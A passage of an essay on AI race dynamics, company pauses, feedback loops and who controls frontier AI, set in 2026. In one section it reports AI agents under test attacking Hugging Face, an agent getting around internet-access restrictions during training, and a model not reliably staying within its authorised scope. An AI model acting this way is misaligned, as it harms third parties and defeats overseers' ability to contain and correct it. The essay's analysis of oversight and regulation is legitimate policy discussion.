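A government can impose the fine, and courts can have a similar effect by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Without such rules, A and B would still race even if each racing company also did 50 points of damage to everyone else, because harm to the public doesn't affect the result. In the last row, each company would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Anthropic described a similar position in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

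Inspections can provide that confidence. Suppose that A and B agree to pause, but A secretly races. B finds out after a fraction t of the period and races for the rest. A gets 7 points for the first part and 1 for the rest, or 7t + (1 − t) = 1 + 6t on average. This is more than the 5 points it would get by keeping the agreement only if t is greater than 2/3. Inspections therefore only need to catch A within the first two-thirds of the period. Anthropic warns that even this could be difficult, because a company can hide a model's training far more easily than a country can hide missile silos.

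People can escape the trap in the first table by cooperating, but agreements and inspections would no longer help in Kaczynski's final stage. If companies and their customers had become so dependent on machines that a joint pause brought each company 0 points, A and B would both prefer racing, which brings them 1 point each.

### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI paused, postponed or cancelled work on its models several times in 2026. In July, agents that it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.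 OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

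These decisions count against the claim that companies can no longer stop, and against Forster's prediction that people would get used to the warnings. But Wiener warned that an off switch is of limited use to people who learn too late that they should have pressed it. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack of 11 to 13 July.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January,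 to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait at least 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei doesn't want a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, companies are in the trap from the payoff table. If he wouldn't want one even then, he thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger.

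### What the pauses cost

The pauses seem to have done little harm so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't mean that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in a document for investors in October. The company had also released two new models on 9 November, so customers had something new to buy. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

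Not all rivals waited. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a six-week delay loses few customers, the payoffs are like those in the row where a lone racer gets only 6 points, and companies can be careful without much harm to their business. A company that delayed for a year could lose most of its market. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of whether any company would accept that risk.

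Customers could also keep using older models throughout these pauses, so the pauses did not test what would happen if people had to do without AI. A little evidence comes from METR (2026), which tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and found that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Even those who declined because they did not want to work without AI might well manage without it in an emergency.

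The proposed waiting periods are short as well. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that once AI starts to build its own successors, six more generations of Claude would take it to a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days after each generation would then delay this by 84 days, which he calls far too little. Amodei describes the 14 days as a first small step and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Six waits of 90 days would add up to almost a year and a half.

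### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

How much time people have to react depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Suppose that people make an improvement worth 1 unit, and that AI uses every improvement to produce a further one g times as large. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is 0.5, this comes to 2, so the loop doubles the value of what people put in, but it dies down unless they keep adding something new. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else, such as computing power, runs out. Similarly, the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor continues by itself only if each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Amodei compares his waiting period to a reactor's control rod.

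Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. This is consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled, because a loop with g = 0.5 could also produce a doubling. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI research would slow down without human contributions, so Anthropic and OpenAI still have a practical way to stop it. However, g could rise as AI takes over more of the work.

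### The objection that companies are taking control

Critics of the argument can object that people in companies, not machines, are taking control away from everyone else. Executives made all the decisions to pause in 2026. OpenAI chose when to resume its large training run in August, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its security is good enough. No regulator or court had to agree. Kaczynski considered this possibility in the same passage that Joy quotes, where he wrote that if people kept control of the machines, large systems would be in the hands of "a tiny elite".

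Outsiders also depend on the companies to learn how far research has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, since a public guide to faster AI research could intensify the race. Readers still have to trust METR as Hardwig's driver trusts a mechanic, but Anthropic decides which parts of METR's report they can read.

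Anthropic itself judges when it has crossed its safety thresholds. One of these is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. By then, according to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

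On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress. But outsiders can check little when the threshold depends on the company's own forecast.

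The objection is right about 2026. People at the companies could still stop the machines, while most other people had no say, so control still existed but had become more concentrated. This doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because executives are subject to competition too. A chief executive who would like to stop but expects to lose customers by stopping has less control than his position suggests. Ruxandra Teslo, whom thezvi quotes, said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. If executives also stop following their models' research, they could lose the ability to correct it, which nobody outside the company ever had.

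The objection matters most for the choice of remedy. If the danger comes from the companies as well as the machines, outsiders need the power to look inside the companies and intervene. Letting a few careful companies keep everything secret might be reasonable if machines were the only danger. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, and regulators who can block the training or use of a dangerous model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In the payoff table, such rules would work like the fine, because they would also apply to a company's rivals.

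Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, finds this dangerous too. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulators, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would apply the rules only to the leading developers, which protects small companies for now, but not if they want to catch up. A legislature could reduce the risk by making regulators publish their reasons and letting companies challenge decisions in court. The regulators would also need staff who can follow AI research, and most people with that skill work for the companies they would regulate.
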